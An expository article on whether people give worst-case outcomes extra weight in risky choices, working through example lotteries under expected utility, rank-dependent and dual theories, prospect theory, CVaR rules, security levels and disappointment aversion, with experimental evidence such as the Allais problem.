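# Do Worst-Case Outcomes Get Extra Weight in Risky Decisions?

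## Moments and the downside tail: what the claim says

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. Its basic object is the lottery, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Owning a share, leaving a house uninsured against fire and calling a busy helpline are all lotteries in this sense, even though people facing these choices don't see such a list. Economists and psychologists have long suspected that when people compare lotteries, they give the worst outcomes more weight than the usual summary numbers would suggest. These outcomes make up the downside tail, which consists of low amounts when the outcomes are money and long delays when they are waiting times.

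The claim is easy to agree with but rather hard to state, because "more than expected" needs a benchmark and researchers have used several. A concrete example with two lotteries helps.

- Lottery A pays $10 with probability 0.1 and $50 with probability 0.9.
- Lottery B pays $42 with probability 0.9 and $82 with probability 0.1.

A probably pays a decent sum but has a small chance of paying much less, while B probably pays slightly less than that sum but has a small chance of a windfall. Ebert (2015) points out in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments* that many serious risks in life resemble A because they involve large losses at small probabilities.

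### The four moments

Statisticians summarize a distribution with a few numbers called moments. The mean is the average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For A it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and for B it is 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 82 = 46.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In A, $10 is $36 below the mean and $50 is $4 above it, so the variance is 0.1 × 36² + 0.9 × 4² = 144. B has the same distances in opposite directions ($42 is $4 below the mean and $82 is $36 above it), so its variance is also 144. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is $12 for both.

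Skewness measures lopsidedness as the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance, so skewness is −2.67 for A (−4,608 / 1,728) and +2.67 for B. Kurtosis uses fourth powers instead, which removes the sign and makes far-out values dominate the sum. It is 8.1 for both lotteries, against 3 for a normal distribution (the bell curve). Kurtosis therefore shows that each lottery has one remote outcome, but not whether that outcome is a low $10 or a high $82.

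### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

Moments use the whole distribution, while some other summary numbers describe only the tail. A percentile is the value that a given share of cases fall at or below. The 5th percentile is $10 in A and $42 in B. Risk managers in finance call a percentile of losses "value at risk".

A percentile does not reflect how bad the outcomes below it are. The 20th percentile is $50 in A and $42 in B, so A is the safer lottery by that measure. A's 20th percentile would still be $50 if its $10 outcome were replaced with bankruptcy.

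Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages all outcomes within a stated worst share of cases. The worst tenth of A averages $10 and the worst tenth of B averages $42. The worst fifth of A is split equally between the $10 and $50 outcomes, so it averages $30, while B stays at $42. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to distributions like these, where probability is concentrated on individual outcomes, and recommended it because it captures dangers beyond the value at risk. The result depends on which share is chosen, however. Over the worst half of cases, both lotteries average $42, so CVaR no longer distinguishes between them.

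| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $46 | $46 |
| Standard deviation | $12 | $12 |
| Skewness | −2.67 | +2.67 |
| Kurtosis | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 20th percentile | $50 | $42 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $10 | $42 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | $30 | $42 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | $42 | $42 |

### Expected utility

Expected utility, the standard theory of risky choice, assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and values a lottery by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. It uses neither moments nor percentiles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. The contentious axiom is independence, which requires that if a person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions does not reverse the preference.

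Economists usually take the utility of money to be concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Concavity produces risk aversion and makes low outcomes matter a great deal. Under logarithmic utility of the payoffs, a form Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, lottery A is worth as much as a sure $42.57 and lottery B as much as a sure $44.91. A person with this utility function prefers B because $10 has low utility, even though they weight that outcome by exactly its probability of 0.1.

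Concavity alone does not guarantee a preference for B over A. If utility is quadratic (a concave curve with a constant rate of bending), expected utility depends only on mean and variance, and A and B tie. B has higher expected utility when the curve bends more sharply at low amounts than at high ones, meaning its third derivative is positive. Economists call this property prudence. It is not unusual, since it follows whenever a person's aversion to a fixed gamble shrinks as the person gets richer. *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* shows that an expected-utility maximiser's liking for a larger third moment parallels a preference for less downside risk. The result covers all two-outcome lotteries, so every utility function with a positive third derivative ranks B above A.

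### Three readings of the claim

Suppose, then, that most people offered A and B choose B. What have they shown about worst cases?

They have shown that mean and variance alone do not determine people's choices. In the mean–variance model that Harry Markowitz brought into portfolio theory in 1952, A and B are equally good, so a systematic preference for either one refutes the model. This conclusion is solid, but it is the weakest reading of the claim that the bad tail counts for more than expected.

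A stronger claim is that the tail matters *beyond all four moments*. Choices between A and B cannot test it, because the two lotteries differ in skewness. Someone who simply likes right-skewed lotteries will pick B, possibly because of the $82 and without considering the $10. No other pair of two-outcome lotteries could test the claim either. Ebert rewrites such lotteries in terms of their first three moments, and Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider likewise observe that mean, variance and skewness determine them uniquely, so two different ones can never match on all three.

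With three outcomes each, a match becomes possible. Here is one:

- Lottery C pays $0 with probability 1/16, $40 with probability 10/16 and $80 with probability 5/16.
- Lottery D pays $20 with probability 5/16, $60 with probability 10/16 and $100 with probability 1/16.

C and D both have a mean of $50, a standard deviation of $22.36, zero skewness and a kurtosis of 2.6, but only C can leave a person with nothing. No model built on these four moments could explain a consistent preference between them. *Chasing Tails* (Kagan, Hyndman and Davis, 2026) makes a claim of this kind about waiting times. In that study, a model that combines a percentile with CVaR fitted participants' choices better than models built on moments.

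Even so, a preference for D over C would be consistent with expected utility. If utility is the square root of the payoff, and every outcome is again weighted by its probability, C is worth a sure $45.53 and D a sure $47.11. Expected utility depends on the entire distribution, so it can reflect differences that four moments miss. The claims that moments fail and that expected utility fails need separate evidence, but evidence for the first is often presented as evidence for the second.

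The strongest claim is that people weigh the worst outcomes more than any plausible utility function allows. The decision weight of such an outcome, which is the weight a person gives it when valuing a lottery, would then exceed its probability. A single choice to avoid the lottery with the worse downside can't establish this, because a defender of expected utility can always explain it with a utility curve that is steep enough at the bottom. One source of better evidence is a set of choices that no single curve fits, typically because together they violate the independence axiom.

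Another is a choice that only an absurd curve fits. A person with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth should value B above A by about a ten-thousandth of a cent, because that curve is almost straight over a range as narrow as $10 to $82. If such people regularly pay a dollar to have B instead of A, logarithmic utility of wealth is not the reason. The defender may answer that people apply their utility function to the payoff alone and ignore the $50,000, which brings back the gap of $2.34. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what counts as "plausible" and on what the utility function applies to.

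### Likely bad outcomes and extreme ones

"Worst case" is also ambiguous in another way. An outcome can count against an option because it is probable or because it is severe, and these two considerations can favor different options.

Two different changes to lottery A would each lower its mean from $46 to $42. One doubles the probability of the $10, from 0.1 to 0.2. The other keeps the probability at 0.1 but replaces the $10 with a loss of $30. A person will mind the doubled probability more if they worry about how often things go wrong, and the $30 loss more if they worry about how badly.

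Lotteries C and D contain the same conflict. C has the lower worst outcome, a 1-in-16 chance of nothing, but D's worst outcome is more likely, a 5-in-16 chance of only $20. CVaR can rank either lottery higher, depending on how much of the tail it averages. Over the worst sixteenth of cases, C averages $0 and D averages $20, but over the worst five sixteenths, C averages $32 and D still averages $20. A person who wants to "avoid the worst case" could sensibly choose either lottery.

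Kagan and colleagues call the tail of a waiting-time distribution "long" when its probability is spread over several high values and "thick" when the probability is concentrated at one of them. Their participants mostly preferred long tails, accepting a more extreme delay as long as it was improbable. If that pattern holds up, it supports the idea that people dislike a likely bad outcome and counts against the idea that they dread the extreme one above all. Neither dislike amounts to overweighting, because an expected-utility maximiser will also object to a higher chance of $10 and to a drop from $10 to −$30, while weighting each outcome by exactly its probability.

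### Where the current wording comes from

The idea that worst cases affect people especially strongly is old, but a recent version shows how easily these meanings are confused. To explain why they study tails, Kagan and colleagues cite three earlier works as showing that "worst-case outcomes are especially salient", where salience is the degree to which something draws attention. They seem to have added the citation late, since two of the three works are missing from the references of Kagan, Hyndman and Davis's July 2024 draft, *Beyond Averages*, which reported aversion to all four moments.

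The three works offer quite different kinds of support. *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which financial professionals primed with a market bust were more fearful and more risk averse than those primed with a boom. This finding concerns how fear affects risk-taking in general. *Last Place Aversion in Queues* (Buell) reports that people who are last in line are less satisfied and more inclined to switch or leave. Being last is a position relative to other people, which someone can dislike without considering a probability distribution.

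The remaining work, *Worst-Case Economics* (2017), is a book about public policy by the economist Frank Ackerman. He argues that governments rely on an inadequate framework, one based on average or likely outcomes, when the real danger lies in the extremes. According to the Progressive Economics Forum's review, *Rethinking the economics of extreme events* (2018), he shows that financial crises are far more common than a normal distribution would imply and expects something similar of climate extremes. He also invokes the "dismal theorem", under which the value of cutting carbon emissions becomes infinite once the analysis includes scenarios that threaten human survival. Ackerman holds that when probabilities are unknown, the best policy is based on the worst credible case.

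Most of this is advice about how much weight governments *should* give to catastrophe, and Ackerman complains that they give it too little. The Progressive Economics Forum review suggests that slow progress on climate change may come from people's inability to imagine the consequences of inaction, which is close to the opposite of worst cases being especially salient. The argument's one observation about ordinary behaviour is that people buy insurance that loses them money on average, to guard against a truly catastrophic outcome. Risk aversion alone can explain this. The person with logarithmic utility over payoffs gives no extra weight to the $10 payoff, but would still trade lottery A, with its mean of $46, for any sure sum above $42.57, accepting an average loss of up to $3.43 to avoid the risk.

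The book has met with some scepticism even as advice. Jefferson (2018), reviewing *Worst-Case Economics* in *The Energy Journal*, found its treatment of precaution sensible but concluded that, beyond the use of scenarios and relevant precautions, "little can be said for 'worst-case economics'". Jefferson had worked in the scenario group of the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and objected that Ackerman considers only optimistic and pessimistic futures, whereas the Shell group also attached subjective probabilities, or "hunches", to its scenarios. The objection also matters for the psychological claim that people give an outcome more weight than its probability. Making that claim requires a probability to compare the weight with, and a rule designed for cases where nobody knows the probabilities cannot supply one.

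## Theories that give bad outcomes more weight than their probability

Expected utility with a concave utility curve can already rank lottery B above lottery A, so a preference for B does not favor a theory that adds weight to bad outcomes. We can isolate the effect of the added weight by assuming that utility is linear, so that an extra dollar adds the same utility at $10 as at $82. Expected utility then values both lotteries at their mean of $46, and any difference from $46 comes from the decision weights.

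### Rank-dependent utility

The obvious way to overweight a rare disaster is to replace its probability p with a larger number φ(p). Psychologists were doing this by the 1950s, and the original prospect theory of 1979 relied on it. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows that this method fails because it can violate stochastic dominance, the requirement that making some outcomes worse and none better never raises a lottery's value. Let φ(p) = p², and consider a coin flip between $50.01 and $50. Each outcome gets a weight of 0.25, so the flip is worth about $25. Removing the extra cent merges the two outcomes into a sure $50 with a weight of 1, so the value doubles to $50 even though one outcome got worse.

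Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, found the repair, which is to transform the probability of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. Order the outcomes from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), and let w be an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Then

value = Σ πᵢ u(xᵢ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The weights always sum to one, so merging two equal outcomes changes nothing. Quiggin's original axioms raised some mathematical questions, which *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) settled with a minor modification. (The philosopher Lara Buchak has since defended a rule of this form as rational.)

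A worst outcome with probability p gets the weight 1 − w(1 − p). If w(q) = q², the $10 in lottery A gets a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost double its probability of 0.1. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) calls a person pessimistic when w(q) ≤ q for every q. A pessimist therefore never gives the worst outcome less weight than its probability.

With both w and the utility curve free, the formula can fit many patterns of choice, but not all. Wakker says its main testable implication is comonotonic independence, a restricted version of the independence axiom. Suppose two lotteries both pay $5 if a particular ball comes out of an urn, and $5 is the worst outcome in each. Cutting that $5 to zero in both lotteries leaves every rank unchanged, so under the theory it can't reverse anyone's preference between them. Raising the $5 until it becomes the best outcome in one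 of them changes its rank, so it could reverse the preference. A systematic reversal after the cut to zero would refute the theory for every w and every utility curve.

### The dual theory, and a pessimist who prefers A

Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, required independence for mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. This gives Quiggin's formula with linear utility, so w alone represents a person's attitude to risk. A lottery with two outcomes is worth the low payoff plus w(probability of the high payoff) times the difference between the two payoffs, so A is worth 10 + 40 × w(0.9) and B is worth 42 + 40 × w(0.1).

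| w(q) | Weight on A's $10 | Weight on B's $82 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.100 | 0.100 | $46.0 | $46.0 |
| q^1.5 | 0.146 | 0.032 | $44.2 | $43.3 |
| q² | 0.190 | 0.010 | $42.4 | $42.4 |
| q³ | 0.271 | 0.001 | $39.2 | $42.0 |

Surprisingly, the person in the second row still prefers A, despite being pessimistic about every lottery and giving the $10 a weight almost one and a half times its probability. With q² the two lotteries tie, and B is preferred only when the pessimism is stronger than that.

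This happens because pessimism also reduces the weight on good outcomes. Rearranging the two formulas shows that B has the higher value exactly when the weights on A's $10 and B's $82 add to more than 0.2, their combined probability. Pessimism raises the first weight and lowers the second. With q^1.5, the weight on the $82 falls by more than the weight on the $10 rises, and with q² the changes cancel.

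Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger (2017), in *Risk Apportionment*, interpret these power functions in terms of repeated draws. A person with w(q) = q² values a lottery as if it were drawn twice and the worse result paid out. With q³, the worst of three draws is paid out. In A, the chance of at least one $10 in two draws is 0.19. In B, the chance of drawing $82 both times is 0.01.

The tie at q² also follows from a more general result. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, show that under rank-dependent utility the premium a person would pay to avoid a small risk has two parts. One is proportional to the variance and to the curvature of utility. The other is proportional to the curvature of the weighting function and to the "maxiance", which is the expected value of the better of two draws, minus the mean. A and B have the same variance and the same maxiance ($3.60).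 Roughly speaking, neither kind of curvature favors one over the other, so the ranking depends on how the curvature changes.

Third derivatives measure that change. Eeckhoudt and colleagues call a positive third derivative of the weighting function w "dual prudence", by analogy with prudence. The derivative is negative for q^1.5, zero for q² and positive for q³, and the preference in the table shifts from A to B in the same order. With linear utility, anyone whose w has a positive third derivative prefers B.

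It would be convenient if dual prudence always meant aversion to the downside tail. Unfortunately it doesn't, and Eeckhoudt and colleagues have an example that brings this out. A person has equal chances of $2 and $3, and must also take a gamble that loses $2 with probability 1/3 and gains $1 with probability 2/3. They can take the gamble in the $2 case or in the $3 case:

- Lottery E (gamble taken in the $2 case) pays $0 with probability 1/6 and $3 with probability 5/6.
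- Lottery F (gamble taken in the $3 case) pays $1 with probability 1/6, $2 with probability 1/2 and $4 with probability 1/3.

E and F have the same mean and variance, but E is skewed to the left and has a chance of paying nothing. A prudent expected-utility maximiser prefers to take the gamble when better off and so chooses F. The person with w(q) = q² values each option at the average of the worse of two draws, which is $2.08 for E and $1.92 for F, and so chooses E. The person with w(q) = q³, who preferred B to A, also chooses E, valuing it at $1.74 and F at $1.65. That person gives a worst outcome of probability 0.1 a weight nearly three times its probability.

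For someone who gives extra weight to low-ranked outcomes, F's weakness is that it pays $2 or less two thirds of the time. The formula adds weight to everything near the bottom of the ranking, including mediocre outcomes that are quite likely, and the weight added to those can matter more than a small chance of getting nothing.

The authors then construct pairs that do test dual prudence. One pair, scaled up here, starts from equal chances of $3, $6 and $12. Moving the lower two payoffs $1 each towards one another, and then the upper two $1 each away from one another, gives $4, $4 and $13. Doing the opposite gives $2, $8 and $11. The worse of two draws averages $5 in both lotteries, and people with dual prudence prefer the first. Some expected-utility maximisers prefer the first and others the second, because the first is more right-skewed but also has the higher variance (18 against 14).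 Each theory defines downside aversion by holding a different measure of overall risk fixed, so an experiment that matches lotteries on variance cleanly tests prudence but not dual prudence.

The dual theory has trouble explaining why people deliberately split their savings between a risky asset and a safe one. Under the theory, doubling all of a lottery's payoffs doubles its value, so an investor choosing between the two assets should put everything into whichever is worth more. Splitting is consistent with the theory only if the two are worth exactly the same to the investor.

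### Prospect theory's weighting function raises both tails

Both of the theories above leave the shape of w open. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it. They combined Quiggin's approach with their own earlier theory to get cumulative prospect theory, which evaluates gains and losses separately and weights each with its own function. For gains they used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

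Tversky and Kahneman (1992) recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory. Over three one-hour sessions, each student chose repeatedly between a lottery and a series of sure amounts. The median value of γ, the parameter that sets the curvature of the probability weighting function, was 0.61 for gains, and the corresponding median for losses was 0.69.

At 0.61, w(0.9) is 0.71 and w(0.1) is 0.19. The worst outcome of A gets a weight of 0.29, almost three times its probability, and the best outcome of B gets 0.19, almost twice its probability. The curve is an inverse S, steep at both ends and flat in the middle, so it gives extra weight to unlikely outcomes at both extremes. With linear utility, A's value falls to $38.5 and B's rises to $49.5, above its mean. Adding the slight curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated (an exponent of 0.88) changes these values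 only to $37.8 and $49.2. Loss aversion, the theory's other well-known component, does not apply here because every payoff is a gain.

With linear utility, B is worth $11.0 more than A. About $7.5 of that comes from overweighting A's $10 and $3.5 from overweighting B's $82, so both contribute to the preference for B. But someone could also prefer B only because they overweight the $82. A person with w(0.9) = 0.9 and w(0.1) = 0.3 weights A's $10 by exactly its probability and still prefers B by $8.

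Pricing each lottery separately would show the difference, and Tversky and Kahneman's data include a pair very close to A and B. The students' median value for a 90% chance of $100 and otherwise $50 was $83, $12 below the mean payoff. Their median for a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise $50 was $59, $4 above the mean payoff. Concave utility could explain the discount on the first lottery but not the premium on the second. This is fairly good evidence that some of the taste for right-skewed lotteries comes from the upside, though the data come from 25 people.

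The extra weight on the worst case also depends on whether people see the outcomes as gains or losses. For losses, the theory applies the weighting function starting from the worst outcome. With the parameter estimate of 0.69 for losses, a worst loss of probability 0.1 gets a weight of only 0.17, against 0.29 for the worst of several gains. Tversky and Kahneman found the formula a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether, so the formula is no guide to very unlikely disasters.

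### Trading the mean against the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can be used to choose between lotteries as well as to measure their risk. In a common version, a lottery's value is (1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR, where λ is between 0 and 1 and CVaR is the average outcome in the worst share s of cases. With λ = 0.5 and s = 10%, A is worth $28 and B $44.

This rule is a special case of Yaari's dual theory. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) covers a family of measures built from CVaRs that represent preferences in the dual theory, and *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) writes every member of the family as a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The mean is the CVaR of the worst 100% of outcomes, so the rule is a mixture of two CVaRs. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds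 of Risk Measures* (2023) gives CVaR's weighting function, which consists of two straight lines. The rule multiplies the probability of every outcome inside the tail by (1 − λ) + λ/s, which is 5.5 in this example, and the probability of every outcome outside it by 1 − λ, or 0.5.

The multiplier is the same throughout the tail, so for a given tail average, the severity of the worst case doesn't affect the value. Replacing A's 10% chance of $10 with a 5% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of $20 leaves its value at $28. Someone who likes A less after this change is not following this rule, at least not with this tail. The choice of tail can also reverse the ranking of A and B. Over the worst 80% of cases, A averages $45 and B $42, so someone who defines the tail that broadly prefers A.

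Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, prove that someone who judges by CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, can accept a lottery however large its possible loss becomes. Take a lottery that loses $1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains $1. Its worst 10% averages a gain of 80 cents, because it combines the 1% chance of losing with a 9% chance of gaining. Multiply the stakes by a million and the worst 10% averages a gain of $800,000, so anyone who judges by this number accepts the lottery at any scale. Under many standard utility functions, including concave ones, a person would refuse once the possible loss was large enough. In this respect CVaR can be less sensitive to catastrophe than ordinary expected utility, even though regulators adopted it to capture tail risk (the Basel III banking accord replaced value at risk with expected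 shortfall).

### Security levels

Other theories give extra weight only to the single worst outcome. Gilboa (1988), in *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria*, proposed that a lottery's value increases with its expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome. Jaffray's model, in *Choice under risk and the security factor* (1988), likewise makes preferences depend on expected utility and the "security level" that an option guarantees. Both researchers were responding to the finding that people put extra value on certainty.

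The simplest version gives half the weight to the mean and half to the minimum. A is then worth $28 and B $44, the same as under the CVaR rule, because the worst tenth of A is its minimum. The two rules differ when the bad outcome becomes rarer. If the chance of $10 in A falls to one in a million, the CVaR rule values the lottery within a fraction of a cent of $50, but the security-level rule values it at about $30 and jumps to $50 only when the chance reaches zero. This rule is the purest version of the idea that people fear the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is.

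According to *Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds*, these models handle the classic violations of expected utility well, but experiments suggest that people systematically depart from them when the probability of a bad or good outcome is low. To fix this, the paper proposes a probability threshold below which people don't register the outcome at all.

A second problem is that choices between lotteries with the same worst outcome should obey expected utility, because the lotteries have the same security level. Tversky and Kahneman cite a result of Drazen Prelec's that contradicts this. Most of his respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. But most also preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 plus a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. The second choice is the first with a 32% chance of $20,000 added to both sides, so the two preferences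 violate independence, even though the worst outcome is $0 in all four lotteries. The pattern is also a problem for thoroughgoing pessimism, such as a weighting function of q² or q³, because it requires w to be steeper near zero than at higher probabilities, as the inverse S is.

### Disappointment aversion

In the theory of Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, an outcome gets extra weight if it falls short of what the lottery as a whole is worth. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, put the definition in a form that is easy to work with. The value v of a lottery is the number at which

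expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment,

where elation is the amount by which utility exceeds v, disappointment is the amount by which it falls short, and each average counts the other cases as zero. A positive β means disappointment aversion and β = 0 gives back expected utility.

With linear utility and β = 1, A is worth $42.7 and B is worth $44.1. The value for A checks out because its expected elation, 0.9 × (50 − 42.73) = 6.55, is twice its expected disappointment, 0.1 × (42.73 − 10) = 3.27, as β = 1 requires. But B beats A for every β other than zero, including the negative values that describe elation seekers, who are drawn to the $82. A choice of B therefore doesn't show whether a person is disappointment averse.

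Bellini and colleagues also show that the rule is equivalent to a game against a hostile Nature that can multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + β, and chooses the event that the outcome is disappointing. This relates the rule to the maxmin rules for unknown probabilities. All disappointing outcomes, including the worst, get the same multiplier.

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul’s Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, point out that for lotteries with two outcomes, Gul's theory is a special case of rank-dependent utility, with w(p) = p / (1 + (1 − p)β). This curve bends only one way, so it can't produce an inverse S. They tested the theory on existing data about money and years of life. In the money experiment, 40 French economics students first made choices that yielded a series of payoffs equally spaced in utility. For each payoff between the top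 and bottom ones, they then gave the probability of winning the top payoff, and otherwise getting the bottom one, that would make the gamble as good as receiving the middle payoff for sure. Each answer gives an estimate of β, and under Gul's theory the estimates should agree apart from noise. Instead, they rose with the probability of the better outcome, as they would for people with an inverse-S weighting function.

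Another test uses mixtures of lotteries. Gul's theory satisfies betweenness, which implies that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries values a coin flip between them the same as either one. *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* (Wang and Wu, 2022) discusses a contrasting case, the dual theory with a convex w, where the mixture is never better than the better of the two lotteries. It can be worse than both, as it is for the person with q², who values A and B at $42.4 each but a coin flip between them at $41.0. Experimental evidence on betweenness is mixed. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that Camerer and Ho found systematic violations in 1994, while Blavatskyy argued in 2006 that random error could explain most recorded violations.

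A fixed β also prevents the extra weight on disappointing outcomes from decreasing as the stakes grow, which *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) treats as a limitation.

### Telling the theories apart

Nearly all of these rules can produce a preference for B. Lotteries C and D are more informative because C's worst outcome is more extreme, while D's is more likely. In this table, utility is linear except in the first row, and the CVaR and security-level rules give half the weight to the mean.

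| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, square root | $44.6 | $45.4 | $45.5 | $47.1 |
| Dual theory, q² | $42.4 | $42.4 | $39.1 | $39.1 |
| Dual theory, q³ | $39.2 | $42.0 | $34.2 | $33.0 |
| Prospect theory weights, 0.61 | $38.5 | $49.5 | $43.8 | $46.9 |
| Mean and CVaR, worst 10% | $28.0 | $44.0 | $32.5 | $35.0 |
| Mean and CVaR, worst 30% | $41.3 | $44.0 | $40.8 | $35.0 |
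| Mean and security level | $28.0 | $44.0 | $25.0 | $35.0 |
| Disappointment aversion, β = 1 | $42.7 | $44.1 | $44.4 | $42.9 |

Three of the rules that give bad outcomes extra weight lead to choosing B and then C, the lottery that can pay nothing. The q³ pessimist gives C's $0 almost three times its probability, but also raises the weight on D's $20 from 0.31 to 0.68, which lowers D's value by more than C's falls. The square-root maximiser picks D without distorting any probabilities, so avoiding the $0 is not a sign of overweighting.

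Telling the theories apart requires other observations. Unlike salience theory, all of the rules above assign a lottery a value that doesn't depend on the alternative, so the tests below can use prices as well as choices.

| Observation | Counts against | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a shared worst outcome, with all ranks unchanged, reverses a preference | Expected utility, rank-dependent utility, dual theory, mean–CVaR rules | Disappointment aversion |
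| A person prices B above its mean of $46 | Concave expected utility, pessimistic weights, mean–CVaR rules, disappointment aversion with linear or concave utility | Inverse-S weights |
| A person indifferent between two lotteries avoids a coin flip between them | Expected utility, disappointment aversion | Pessimistic rank-dependent weights, security levels |
| An investor splits savings between one safe and one risky asset | Dual theory, mean–CVaR rules | Theories with curved utility |
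| A person cares how payoffs are spread within the worst 10%, with their average fixed | Mean–CVaR rule for the worst 10% | Concave expected utility, q³ weights, security levels |
| The discount for a bad outcome shrinks smoothly to nothing as its probability does | Security levels | Expected utility, continuous weighting functions, disappointment aversion |
| Independence fails among lotteries with the same worst outcome | Expected utility, security levels | Inverse-S weights |
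| Estimates of β rise with the chance of the better outcome | Disappointment aversion | Inverse-S weights |

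## Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities

Most of these theories began as attempts to explain choices in the laboratory, where an experimenter tells people every outcome and its probability. The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous of these choices in 1953. Their key feature is a 1% chance of getting nothing.

### The Allais problem

Allais posed two choices between sums in francs.

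| | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: sure million | – | 100% | – |
| Choice 1: gamble | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Choice 2: smaller prize | – | 11% | 89% |
| Choice 2: larger prize | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people take the sure million in choice 1 and the larger prize in choice 2. No utility curve is consistent with both decisions, though each seems sensible alone. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of 1 million is 1 and that of 5 million is v, the gamble in choice 1 has an expected utility of 0.10v + 0.89, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the sure million only if v is below 1.1. In choice 2, the option with the larger prize has an expected utility of 0.10v and the other 0.11, so the same person takes the larger prize only if v is above 1.1. The two choices differ only in what both options pay with 89% probability, which is 1 million in choice 1 and nothing in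 choice 2. Under the independence axiom, this shared payoff should not affect which option people prefer.

Extra weight on the 1% chance of nothing removes the contradiction. Suppose a person gives that chance a weight of 5%, lowers the weight on the 89% chance of a million to 85%, and treats choice 2 as before. The gamble is now worth 0.10v + 0.85, so the person prefers the sure million whenever v is below 1.5. If v is between 1.1 and 1.5, this person makes the common pair of choices.

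The weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains gives the 1% a weight of almost 9%, though they did not trust their formula at such small probabilities. The resulting range for v is still narrow, from 1.05 to 1.47. With the slightly curved utility they estimated alongside it, v is about 4.1, and the theory predicts that people take the gamble. The weighting can therefore explain why people refuse the gamble only if 5 million is worth less to them than about one and a half times 1 million.

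A person who simply likes guarantees would make the same choices as one who dreads the worst case, because only the 1% chance of nothing keeps the gamble from guaranteeing a million. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, called this pattern a certainty effect, in which people underweight merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones.

In their later paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave a version of the problem to 156 money managers, with payoffs of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. Of these managers, 53% showed the Allais pattern. The percentages for the separate questions imply that only 8% showed the opposite violation. Random error should produce both violations about equally often, so it is a poor explanation. In a version for 98 Stanford students, with prizes of $10 and $30 that depended on a football match, the corresponding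 figures were 46% and 16%.

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais pattern fragile. The pattern tends to appear when payoffs are high and hypothetical and when the middle payoff is close to the highest, and some other designs tend to reverse it. This need not count against decision weights, since by the arithmetic above they produce the pattern only when the two prizes are close in utility.

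### Estimating the weight on the worst outcome

Experimenters usually estimate decision weights by finding the sure amount that people value as much as a lottery, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their 25 students and 56 two-outcome lotteries. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, later used this method with seven lotteries that paid $25 or nothing, and their main analysis covers 143 people. According to the *Supplement to “On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory”* (2020), participants on average valued a 95% chance of the $25 at $21.63, about $2 less than its mean payoff, and a 5% chance at $2.88, more than double its mean payoff.

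Fitting the usual curve to each set of answers gives these weights for the worse of two outcomes:

| Probability of the worse outcome | Gains, Tversky and Kahneman | Gains, Bernheim and Sprenger | Losses, Tversky and Kahneman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| 10% | 29% | 22% | 17% |
| 25% | 43% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 58% | 54% | 45% |

A worst outcome with a probability of 10% typically gets about two to three times that weight if it is a gain.

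The general shape seems to hold across many countries. In *All over the map*, l’Haridon and Vieider (2019) measured the risk preferences of 2,939 people in 30 countries. In every country, attitudes to risk shifted with the probabilities involved, a pattern called likelihood-dependence. The level of risk aversion was less consistent, and people in poorer countries tolerated considerably more risk on average than people in rich ones.

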